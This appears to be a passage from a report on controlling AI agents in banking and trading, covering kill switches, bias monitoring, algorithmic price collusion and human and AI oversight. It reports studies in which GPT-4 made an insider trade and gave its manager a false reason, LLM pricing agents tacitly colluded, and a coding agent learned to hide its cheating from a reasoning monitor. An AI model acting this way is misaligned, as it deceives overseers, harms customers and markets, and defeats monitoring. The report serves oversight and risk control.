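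Agents built on language models can also trade on false news, because they act on what they read. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and US share prices fell by about 1% before recovering within minutes. Suppose a fund tells an agent to reduce its exposure to the oil price, and the agent reads a hoax about a peace deal. It sells $3 million of oil futures, which is within its $5 million limit. The order follows the fund's instruction, but the reason for it is false. The fund could require a second, independent source before any news-based sale above $1 million, though it would then sometimes sell a few minutes late.

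Part of an instruction's purpose can be written as an exact rule. "Reduce exposure" means that every order must leave the fund less exposed, and software can check that in microseconds. The check would stop an agent that misread the instruction from buying even a small amount of oil.

An order can also be unlawful because of what the agent knows. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio for a firm that badly needed better results. After receiving a tip about an unannounced merger, it bought the shares in about three quarters of runs, although its manager had made clear that the firm did not approve of insider trading. It usually gave its manager a different reason for the trade. GPT-4 is now an old model, and this was one scenario designed to put it under pressure,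 so the rate is weak evidence about current agents. No limit on price or size would have stopped these trades, but a rule that considers the agent's earlier steps could have, by escalating any order in a company's shares after the agent has read restricted information about that company.

More recent experiments have mostly measured whether agents make money. In October 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts. Four had lost money when the contest ended in early November, two of them more than half. These results are weak evidence about skill because the contest lasted under three weeks, and a trade can lose money without being wrong. More important for controls, Nof1 observed that when it listed prices newest first, several models read them as oldest first, even though the prompt specified the sequence. A share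 that had risen from $100 to $105 would then appear to have fallen, and the agent might sell when its strategy called for buying. Limits on order size and price would not catch this mistake, because both would be normal.

Tests of controls on trading agents are rarer, and the SAGE-Fin tests described earlier used cases that its own designers had written.

European regulators have so far applied the existing trading rules to AI. ESMA says that a firm engages in algorithmic trading if software determines any detail of an order, such as its timing or quantity, even if a person approves the order before it goes out. A bank therefore can't avoid RTS 6 by having a trader click "approve" on an agent's orders. The rules on algorithmic trading do not apply if the software only suggests an investment and a person decides the order's details and places it without an algorithm.

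ESMA also notes that some firms use advanced AI to generate trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often without human intervention. It expects firms to consider the full range of signals the AI could produce when they set their limits. Suppose the software multiplies each signal by 5,000 shares, and the old model's signals never went above 1. If a new model could output 40, the same software could try to buy 200,000 shares. The firm should test its limits with a signal of 40, even if the model has never produced one that high.

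ESMA suggests that firms consider new tests after changes such as retraining a model, and warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. The EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI trading as high-risk, but its list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually. In April 2025, the Bank of England warned that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make such stress more likely. This risk is still hypothetical, and order limits would not detect it.

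### The cost of stopping

A kill switch cancels orders that have not yet matched, but it does not undo completed trades. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still had over $6 billion of unwanted positions and was exposed to further price changes while it closed them.

Stopping an agent after it makes a purchase but before it places the trade meant to offset the risk leaves the firm exposed. For example, if the agent has bought $20 million of shares but not yet sold the matching index futures, a 2% fall in the market costs the firm about $400,000.

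In 2018, a client's transfer of a large holding required Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction, with no price limit and no matching sale. The purchase pushed the price up, and when it fell back the next morning, Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had worked as designed, but the two orders were safe only together, so a control that blocks one order in a pair should also hold the other.

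RTS 6 requires, in general terms, that a firm be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market and have another way to manage the orders and positions left behind. One practical method is a "reduce-only" mode, in which the firm rejects any order that would increase its overall risk but still accepts hedges and sales that reduce it. A trader or separate software should choose those orders, because a faulty agent may also miscalculate its hedges.

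This also makes it easier to stop early. Suppose stopping a healthy agent costs $200,000 on average, and leaving a faulty one running for five minutes while staff investigate costs an extra $5 million. By the rule used earlier for payments, the firm should stop the agent if the chance of a fault is above 3.8%. If a reduce-only mode cuts the cost of a false alarm to $20,000, the threshold falls to 0.4%, so the firm can act on much weaker evidence.

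Market-wide halts involve a similar trade-off on a larger scale. A pause gives people time to check whether a price fall has a real cause and to place new buy orders. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a Chicago exchange paused its main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover soon afterwards. But the pause did not cover individual shares, some of which later traded for as little as a cent.

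A halt in one market can move selling to another. An investor who can't sell a paused share may sell futures or the shares of a similar company instead. An AI agent with a deadline to reduce its exposure may do the same, so a firm that wants its agent to wait should restrict the overall exposure the agent can trade, not only the paused share. Pauses can also interfere with hedging. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because the traders who normally keep fund prices close to that value could not reliably price or hedge the funds.

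Traders who expect a halt may also sell sooner to avoid being trapped. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt when its main share index moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January, the index fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within a minute or two. The authorities suspended the system that day, its fourth trading day in force. Prices were already falling for other reasons, including worries about China's currency, so it is unclear how much of the selling the halt caused. But the two thresholds were too close together, because anyone still holding shares after the first halt knew that another 2% fall would stop them from selling until the next day. The US thresholds, 7% and 13%, are further apart.

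## Harm that appears only across many decisions

Most of the controls described so far check one loan, payment or order at a time. Some rules apply only to a total or a rate, so a firm can break them even when every decision passes its own check.

In a payment example from *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), an AI agent makes five transfers to one account, totaling $24,000, each under the threshold for a single transfer. A rule that limits the total of repeated transfers to the same destination to $5,000 blocks the agent. A second monitor, which compares the agent's mix of operations with its previous 100 operations, reaches only 0.0018 after four operations, against an alarm level of 0.085.

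Keeping a running total works when a rule applies to a sum. Disparate impact is harder to monitor because it is a gap between approval rates.

### One rule, two approval rates

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at the Santander AI Lab, designed an architecture called ARIA to govern groups of agents and models. They start with a counterexample. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has thin files, meaning short or sparse credit records. The lender is less sure about those applicants, so it marks them down:

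score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × s

Here s is the uncertainty of the estimate, and λ sets how heavily the lender penalises uncertainty. The lender approves anyone whose score reaches the cut-off.

Suppose creditworthiness in both groups is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The cut-off is 0, the estimates contain no other noise and λ is 0.4. If s is 0.5 for thick files and 1.5 for thin ones, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.6. The lender therefore approves the 42.1% of thick-file applicants whose creditworthiness is at least 0.2, but only the 27.4% of thin-file applicants who reach 0.6. About 15% of thin-file applicants are refused a loan that an equally creditworthy person with a longer record would get.

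The check on each decision tests whether two applicants with the same score get the same answer. Every decision passes because the lender subtracts the penalty for thin credit files before it compares scores. The penalty may have a business reason, since a lender loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan. But if thin files are more common in a protected group, the resulting gap in approvals could support a disparate-impact claim in US mortgage lending.

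Real lenders have faced similar complaints. The advocacy group Better Markets says in its *Response to Consultation* that the lender Earnest used college default rates in a way that penalised graduates of historically Black colleges, even those with strong credit. Earnest settled with Massachusetts while denying the state's allegations. Better Markets adds that examiners of card and car lenders have found disparities that the lenders had no systems to detect.

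In ARIA's first simulation, 200 credit components assessed two equally creditworthy groups over 400 steps. The estimation noise was 0.30 for one group and 0.65 for the other, which had limited credit history. Averaged over 20 runs, the gap in approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41, although no local check failed. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues then added a monitor. Whenever the gap exceeded 0.05, it restricted a tenth of the components and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 0.052.

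The growth was built in, because the components' aversion to uncertainty rose by an average of 0.012 per step. The monitor also received the gap directly, without delay or errors about who belonged to which group. The components were formulas, not language models, and nobody measured what the restrictions would cost a lender. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say the effect sizes will not carry over to real lending.

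### Comparing observed with expected behaviour

ARIA's general-purpose monitor compares what a group of agents has recently done with what the firm expected. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of proportions are. The calculation averages the two sets, measures how far each one lies from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. For observed proportions pᵢ, expected proportions qᵢ and their average mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2,

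D = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ).

D is 0 when the two sets are identical and log 2 when they have nothing in common. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) points out that this fixed range makes values comparable across datasets. ARIA converts D to a score, M₂ = 1 − D/log 2, so a score of 1 means the behaviour is exactly as expected.

M₂ can stay high even after a worrying change in decisions. If a lender expects to approve 60% of applications, refer 20% and refuse 20%, but actually approves 50%, refers 20% and refuses 30%, M₂ falls only to 0.989. If the expected rates still held, M₂ would stay above about 0.997 in 95% of samples of 400 decisions, so 0.989 in a sample of that size is a clear warning. The firm therefore has to base its alarm threshold on the sample size.

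The choice of categories matters just as much. Suppose 10% of applicants have thin files, and their approval rate falls from 60% to 33% while everyone else's rises from 60% to 63%. The lender still approves 60% overall, so a monitor that looks only at total approvals and refusals gives a perfect score. It would detect the change if it counted refused thin-file applicants as a separate category.

The second ARIA simulation tested whether M₂ gives earlier warning than counting prohibited actions. Simulated agents chose among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited, and the monitors sampled 400 decisions at each step. In half of the 200 test episodes, the agents' behaviour drifted. Only their mix of permitted actions changed for the first 70 steps of drift, and then the prohibited action became more common. A violation occurred when the prohibited action exceeded 10% of decisions. With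 false alarms limited to 5% of the episodes without drift for both methods, M₂ typically raised the alarm 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 steps for the count.

Most of that lead came from the 70 harmless steps the researchers had put first. M₂ would have no such lead if agents went straight to the prohibited action. It would also raise a false alarm if a firm's agents changed their behavior for a good reason. Both methods eventually separated every drifting episode from every clean one. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues have not yet compared M₂ with simpler statistical tests for drift, and they say the architecture should be revised or narrowed if M₂ adds nothing beyond them. They also point out that a bank testing its own design has an incentive to find that it works.

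### How many decisions it takes to find a gap

Small groups produce so few decisions that a serious disparity can look like chance. Among 20 thin-file applicants with a true approval rate of 42.1%, a lender should expect about eight approvals, give or take four. At the penalised rate of 27.4%, it should expect five or six, which is within the range expected at the higher rate.

If the lender already knows the thick-file rate p₀ precisely, and the true thin-file rate is p₁, the number of thin-file decisions it needs is roughly

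n = (1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The table applies the formula to a lender that approves 42.1% of thick-file applicants.

| True gap | Thin-file decisions needed | Time at 80 a day | Time at 8 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.6 points | 85 | 2 days | 11 days |
| 5 points | 755 | 10 days | 95 days |
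| 2 points | 4,760 | 60 days | About 20 months |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of decisions required, because the gap is squared in the formula. A lender that splits its applicants by race, sex, region and product at once will soon have groups too small to monitor within a year.

A longer window collects more decisions but dilutes recent ones. If a faulty model goes live today and the monitor averages the past 90 days, a gap of 14.6 points will look like 1.5 points after nine days. The monitor can instead run a short window to catch large, sudden changes and a long one to catch small, lasting ones. Another option is to keep a cumulative sum. After each decision, the software adds the shortfall in approvals below the expected rate, minus a small allowance. If the sum turns negative, the software resets it to zero, and if the sum reaches a set level, the software raises an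 alarm. A small but persistent gap keeps adding to the sum, while chance shortfalls tend to cancel out.

Running many tests produces false alarms. A lender that tests ten groups across ten products every month runs 100 tests, and at a 5% false alarm rate it should expect five false alarms a month. Cutting the rate to 0.1% reduces this to about one every ten months, but the lender then needs 187 thin-file decisions instead of 85 to detect the largest gap in the table. Checking an ordinary test every day and stopping at the first alarm also pushes the false alarm rate above 5%. Daily checks need a test designed for them, such as a cumulative sum with its alarm level set for continuous use.

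Some evidence arrives too late for any of these methods. A lender knows whom it approved but may wait months to learn who defaults. New loans can look safer than old ones because they have had less time to default. If 0.5% of loans normally default within two months and 4% within a year, the lender should compare two-month-old loans with the 0.5% figure. It can also watch for missed first payments, an earlier but less reliable sign. Refused applicants leave no repayment record, so waiting does not show whether they would have repaid.

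### Algorithms that learn not to compete

The harmful pattern can extend across several firms. If two lenders' pricing software settles on a fee of £122 where competition would have produced £100, each fee looks ordinary and each lender has followed its own rules. Economists call this algorithmic collusion when learning software arrives at the higher fee without anyone having designed it to do so.

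Early experiments used Q-learning, in which software tries prices at random, records the profit from each and gradually favours the best. Critics doubted that the results would carry over to real markets. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) noted that some of the results did not hold when random noise was added, and that better learning might make collusion harder. Q-learning also needs a long and costly training period, during which rivals could exploit the software.

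Language models do not need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two pricing agents in a simulated market and told each, in everyday language, to maximise its firm's long-term profit. The instructions did not suggest cooperating, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference to those prices.

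Fish and colleagues also looked for a cause by resetting the simulation to an earlier point and replacing an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than the one they first tested.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that the effect depends on the agents being alike. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open language model, and varied one feature at a time. In the table, a patient agent is one told to maximise profit over a long period.

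| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-term | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Fish and colleagues, by contrast, report that their findings survive when the firms use different pricing agents. Both papers can be right, because the table shows that some differences between agents matter far more than others. When a larger model faced a smaller one, the larger set a high price and the smaller followed, so buying different sizes of the same model is a poor safeguard.

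Newer learning algorithms have also weakened, but not removed, the objection about training time. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that these algorithms can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds of price-setting. That is 137 years if prices are set daily, but 14 hours for a trading program that updates its quotes every second. In 36% of the simulations, the algorithms learned to punish price cuts heavily enough to make a one-round cut unprofitable.

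Trading adds a complication, because the participants don't see each other's orders. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated Q-learning traders who know what an asset is worth. If they all trade heavily on that knowledge, the price moves close to the true value and little profit remains. If they all hold back, each earns more. The software learned to hold back in two ways:

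- When there is little random trading by others, the price reveals whether somebody traded heavily. The programs respond with a period of heavy trading, which wipes out the extra profit, and then return to restraint.
- When there is a lot of random trading, a heavy trade sometimes makes a large loss through bad luck. The program marks that strategy down and stops trying it, so it never corrects the mistake. A lucky heavy trade gets repeated until the program learns its true value. This asymmetry leaves all the programs too cautious.

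The second mechanism partly answers the 2021 criticism, because noise ended one kind of collusion but produced another. Both kinds made prices less accurate and the market less liquid, meaning orders moved the price more. Limits on order size cannot prevent this harm, because it comes from orders that are smaller than they would be without collusion.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself says there was none. The distinction matters in law because antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, as Dou and colleagues note, but other investors get worse prices with or without an agreement.

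Some field evidence exists, but it comes from ordinary goods and services. Keppo and colleagues cite a study by Assad and others, which found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted them. This fits the idea that similarity matters. The evidence for finance still comes from simulations, and the traders simulated by Dou and colleagues knew each asset's value exactly, unlike real traders.

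Before using its own software, a firm can simulate a rival's price cut and see whether the software retaliates. That test would miss the second trading mechanism, which involves no retaliation, so the firm should also compare its simulated profits with what it would earn in a competitive market. Only someone with data from several firms, usually an exchange or a regulator, can see a market-wide pattern.

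### Firms that share a model

Firms that use the same model can also cause harm together by making the same mistake, even when none of them gains from it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can absorb many individual errors as long as the errors are independent. Suppose 50 funds each have a 2% chance of wrongly selling on a given day. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more wrongly sell on the same day is about 1 in 20 million. If all 50 rely on one model, the chance that they all do so is 1 in 50. Each fund's error rate is 2% in both cases, so no fund could detect the difference by testing its own model.

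Better Markets says the danger from common models is already real and cites the crypto crash of October 2025, in which exchanges forcibly closed about $19.3 billion of positions. The crash shows how fast automated selling can spread, but exchanges close positions bought with borrowed money whenever prices fall far enough, whether or not the traders share a model. ICI Global, which represents investment funds, thinks many of the risks from common models have yet to materialize. Better Markets argues more convincingly that controls inside one firm can't measure how many others use the same model, and it wants supervisors to monitor that concentration across the sector.

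Monitoring tools can fail together too. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation*, a consultancy's comment on the Financial Stability Board's June draft, warns that a monitor built on the same family of models as the agent may share its blind spots. If an agent makes 1,000 errors, an independent monitor that misses 10% lets 100 through, while a monitor that shares the agent's blind spots and misses 80% lets 800 through. Banks that buy the same monitor all miss the same errors.

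MSP Advisory recommends a monitor from a different model family and supplier than the agent it watches, along with checks that use no language model, such as matching figures to source documents. It also suggests tracking how often the monitor disagrees with the agent. Too much disagreement should trigger a review of the agent's work, and too little a review of the monitor. Its example of a bank doing this is a composite, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence that it works. Disagreement can also fall because the agent has improved, so the bank should occasionally plant known errors and count how many the monitor finds.

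### What a firm can still change

By the time a monitor detects a pattern, the decisions that produced it have taken effect. The firm can only try to remedy those decisions and change later ones. In the thin-file example, at eight applications a day, the penalty leads the lender to wrongly refuse loans to about 13 people in the 11 days before it can expect to notice. If the lender relied on a quarterly review, the number would reach about 105.

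Before it has proof, the lender can widen referral by sending thin-file applicants who narrowly miss the cut-off to a loan officer. The extra penalty affects about 1.2 applicants a day, whose final scores are between −0.4 and 0. Reviewing them would cost about $47 a day, at the $40 a review used in the earlier credit example. The lender can do this without considering anyone's race, because having a thin file isn't a protected characteristic. The officer should look for new information, such as rent payments. Halving the uncertainty about thin-file applicants would narrow the gap from 14.6 points to about 4 with the same formula and cut-off.

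If the gap is large and comes mainly from one model, the lender can pause that model and use an older scorecard, provided it has kept one ready and checked that it doesn't produce the same gap. The lender can then rerun the refused applications from their stored data and invite the affected people to reapply, though some will already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

Trading and payment firms can tighten a limit shared across agents. If 20 trading agents use the same model and each may hold £5 million, one fault could lead them to build up £100 million of positions. A joint cap would hold the total to £30 million, and the firm could lower the cap as soon as several agents started making the same unusual trade. Pausing all 20 is safer for the firm but can worsen a fall in prices if other firms withdraw their agents at the same time, as with the market halts described earlier.

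A lender that suspects that its pricing agent is following a rival's high fees can switch the same day to charging a fixed margin over its own costs. If 10,000 customers have already paid £122 each instead of £100, the lender would also have to refund a total of £220,000 to correct the overcharge.

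## Human approval and automated monitors

When a control escalates a case, the outcome depends on what the overseer can see, how long they have and what they can change. Firms use four main forms of oversight.

| Form | What the overseer sees | Time available | What the overseer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action ("human-in-the-loop") | The proposed action and whatever evidence the firm attaches | As long as the action can wait | That action |
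| A person watches and can step in ("human-on-the-loop") | Live activity and alerts | From the alert to the point of finality | Any action that is not yet final, and whether the agent continues |
| A person sets limits and can shut the system down ("human-in-command") | Totals, incidents and regular reports | Days or months to set limits, perhaps seconds to shut down | The agent's powers, and whether it runs at all |
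| An AI monitor checks another AI | Potentially every action, and often the agent's written reasoning | Usually milliseconds to seconds | Whatever the firm allows, from raising an alert to blocking |

A clerk approving the £18,400 payment in the cash-machine fraud would have needed to see when the supplier's account number last changed, because the payment matched the altered record. Someone watching a live screen would have had at most nine seconds to stop an instant transfer. The person in command would never have seen the payment, but could have prevented the fraud months earlier by not letting the agent edit supplier records.

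Firms rely heavily on human approval. In a survey by the analyst firm HFS Research, 53% of organisations named human-in-the-loop as their main way of governing AI, but only 18% could question the reasoning behind what they were approving.

### How many reviewers a firm needs

Suppose a firm makes 50,000 decisions a day and escalates 2% of them. Reviewing those 1,000 cases at six minutes each takes 100 hours. If each reviewer spends 6 hours 40 minutes a day on cases, the firm needs 15 reviewers. If volume grows tenfold, the firm can hire more reviewers, spend less time on each case or escalate a smaller share.

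| | Today | Hire more people | Spend less time | Escalate less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 50,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Share escalated | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Cases to review | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Time per case | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 36 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Reviewers | 15 | 150 | 15 | 15 |

A reviewer with 36 seconds can read a summary but can't phone a supplier. Escalating fewer cases keeps the reviews thorough, but software now decides nine out of ten of the cases that a person would have reviewed under the old rule. That may be acceptable if the firm's risk scores put most of the wrong decisions in the tenth that people still review.

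Fifteen people are too few even at today's volume, because they supply exactly the 100 hours of review needed each day and have no spare time to clear the backlog from busy periods. If cases arrive at random over a ten-hour day, averaging 100 an hour, a standard call-centre formula gives an average wait of about four minutes with 11 reviewers on duty and about half a minute with 13. Keeping 13 on duty all day takes about 20 staff.

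An agent can also increase the reviewers' caseload tenfold without any growth in business. If it takes ten steps to reach each decision and the firm escalates 2% of the steps, the reviewers get 10,000 cases a day.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with recommendations from an AI (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). Some used an AI that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either AI, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, but participants' own biases still affected them. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

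Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked members of the public to predict outcomes in lending and pretrial release with help from a risk score. Participants could not judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were. They did not rely on the score more when it performed better, and they responded to it with bias.

A score can also change what reviewers are trying to achieve. In a second experiment by Green and Chen (2021), with 2,140 members of the public, some participants decided on government loans for home improvements. Those who saw a risk score became more risk-averse, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. Their predictions of risk improved, but the programme was meant to help people as well as avoid defaults.

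In three experiments with 1,372 participants, Wharton researchers found that people who received a wrong answer from AI were 15 points less accurate than people working without AI, while their confidence rose. Dawson summarises the experiments in *Human agency, bot battles, rise of the human-AI workforce, GenAI upskilling*. They did not involve lending decisions, and an experienced loan officer might be better at resisting wrong advice.

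Experienced people can also give too little weight to evidence from AI. In *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), auditors received evidence that contradicted a client's accounting estimate, and they proposed smaller corrections when it came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

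A firm therefore has to measure two rates for its reviewers: the share of wrong decisions they catch and the share of right ones they overrule. How often reviewers agree with the software is a poor measure of their performance. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 escalated decisions are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything is right 96% of the time but catches none of the errors. If reviewers catch 70% of the wrong decisions and overrule 5% of the right ones, they correct 28 errors but create 48 new ones.

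Human review can still be worthwhile. If a missed error costs £1,000, overruling a good decision costs £10 and a review costs £4, the firm saves £28,000 a day and spends £4,480. But if both kinds of mistake cost the same, as they might when a lender fully counts a borrower's missed opportunity, the reviewers do more harm than good.

### Alert fatigue and loss of skill

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searched images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

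Fraud reviewers work under similar conditions. If fewer than 2% of alerts are correct, as in the earlier example, a reviewer who clears ten an hour sees a real fraud about once every five hours. People who have seen many false alarms start dismissing alerts without reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Doctors have the same problem. They override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, according to a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, though many of those overrides are justified. The Citigroup trader likewise dismissed hundreds of soft warnings with one click.

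Better AI does not always improve human review. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with AI of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those with the weaker AI.

Over time, reviewers may lose the knowledge they need to disagree. The Financial Stability Board's final guidance lists this deskilling among the risks of AI, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023), one of the few detailed case studies from finance, describes an accounting firm whose staff relied on automated software for years and gradually lost their understanding of the work for which they remained accountable. Both workers and managers can fail to notice such a loss.

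Better data come from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that introduced AI to help find bowel growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

In a bank, the loss of skill would show up when the software fails and staff have to decide cases themselves. Having officers handle 5% of cases without the software would keep them in practice and give the firm a baseline for judging whether the software improves their decisions.

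### Designs that make review more reliable

A bank can test its reviewers by planting payments or loan files with known errors in their queue, much as airport security services test screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. Twenty planted cases a day would take two of the 100 reviewer hours available. If reviewers catch 35 of the first 50, their true catch rate is probably between 56% and 81%. After about a month, with 400 planted cases, the margin of error would narrow to about 4.5 percentage points either side. The enforcement point must identify planted payments and block them, even if a reviewer approves them.

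Planted cases also make errors less rare, which may help reviewers stay alert. But they have to resemble real errors. If every planted case is a misspelt payee, reviewers will learn to look for misspellings.

Reviewers can also record their own view before they see the software's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice about food and nutrition. The 199 participants relied less on wrong advice than people who received the advice with only an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. If recording a view first adds two minutes to each case, the firm needs 20 reviewers instead of 15, so it might use the method only for large loans or for a random sample.

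Explaining how a model works does not reliably help reviewers catch its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Reviewers may do better with the one or two facts most likely to expose an error, such as the age of an income record or the date someone changed an account number.

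In the Wharton experiments, immediate feedback and rewards for accuracy substantially reduced the harm from wrong answers, according to Dawson. A firm can give immediate feedback on planted cases because it already knows the right answers.

### When an AI monitor checks another AI

The main argument for AI monitors is that they can check far more activity than people can. At the large international bank whose agent drafts fraud rules, the system monitors more than 80 million transaction signals a day (葉, 2026, *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險*). Reading them all at one second each would take more than 3,000 people.

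A monitor can also make better use of the reviewers a firm already has. Suppose 100 of the firm's 50,000 daily decisions are wrong, and its escalation rule sends 40 of those 100 to reviewers, who catch 28. An AI monitor checks all 50,000 decisions and flags 60% of the wrong ones, but also mistakenly flags 1% of the right ones.

| | Escalation rule | AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to reviewers | 1,000 | 559 |
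| Wrong decisions among them | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions caught, if reviewers catch 70% | 28 | 42 |
| Review time | 100 hours | 56 hours |

At ten times the volume, the monitor would flag 5,590 cases and the firm would need 84 reviewers. About 16 reviewers would be enough only if the firm cut the monitor's false positive rate to about 0.1% or let the monitor block some cases without human review.

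A fast monitor helps with instant transfers only if it can hold or block them itself, because a person has no time to respond to an alert. The firm then has to accept that the monitor will sometimes stop legitimate transfers.

Researchers have measured detection rates mainly outside finance. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another, an agent that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the main forms of cheating when it could read the agent's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the agent's actions. When the researchers trained the agent with a penalty for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

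*SHADE-Arena* (2025), by Kutasov and colleagues, tested agents that tried to complete a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one. The best monitor gave a harmful run a higher suspicion score than a harmless one 87% of the time. A monitor with that accuracy would be too weak to block payments automatically when harmful runs are rare, because most of the runs it blocked would be harmless. The models tested are more than a year old, and both agents and monitors have since become more capable, so this result doesn't give a current rate for a bank.

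A monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning can also be deceived. The Financial Stability Board's June draft noted that a language model may describe one set of steps to its user while following another. MSP Advisory therefore wants firms to treat written reasoning as "unverified self-report", useful for deciding what to investigate but not as proof of what the agent did. A human reviewer who reads the agent's explanation can be misled in the same way. The record of tool calls, which ordinary software keeps, is better evidence.

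Controls that share blind spots can fail together, and shared blind spots are hard to avoid. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so buying the monitor from another company gives only partial protection. A forged email that deceives the agent may also deceive a monitor that reads it. A monitor that sees only the structured payment and the supplier's history can't be deceived by the email's wording, but it also can't notice that the wording is odd.

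Responsibility can also be unclear when a monitor misses something. The agent's owner may have relied on the monitor, the monitor's owner may have set its alarm level to suit the number of reviewers, and the reviewers never saw the case. One solution is for a single named manager to approve the alarm level, knowing roughly how many errors it will let through. Regulators have been moving in this direction. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered overall accountability more important than having a person in the loop.

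### The Financial Stability Board's guidance, draft and final

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board asked firms to match human oversight to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. It warned that agents could depart from a firm's intentions before staff could notice or intervene, Reuters reported. The board accepted that people cannot review every decision at scale and pointed firms towards AI monitors that alert staff, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. It set stricter expectations for agents that handle customers' money: approval by one or two people above a threshold value, restricted access to payment systems and a record of every transaction.

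The final guidance of 15 October is voluntary and keeps the draft's 12 practices. The Express Tribune reports that it calls for closer oversight of riskier uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The two versions are compatible, because a firm that can't review everything has to decide in advance which actions a person must approve.

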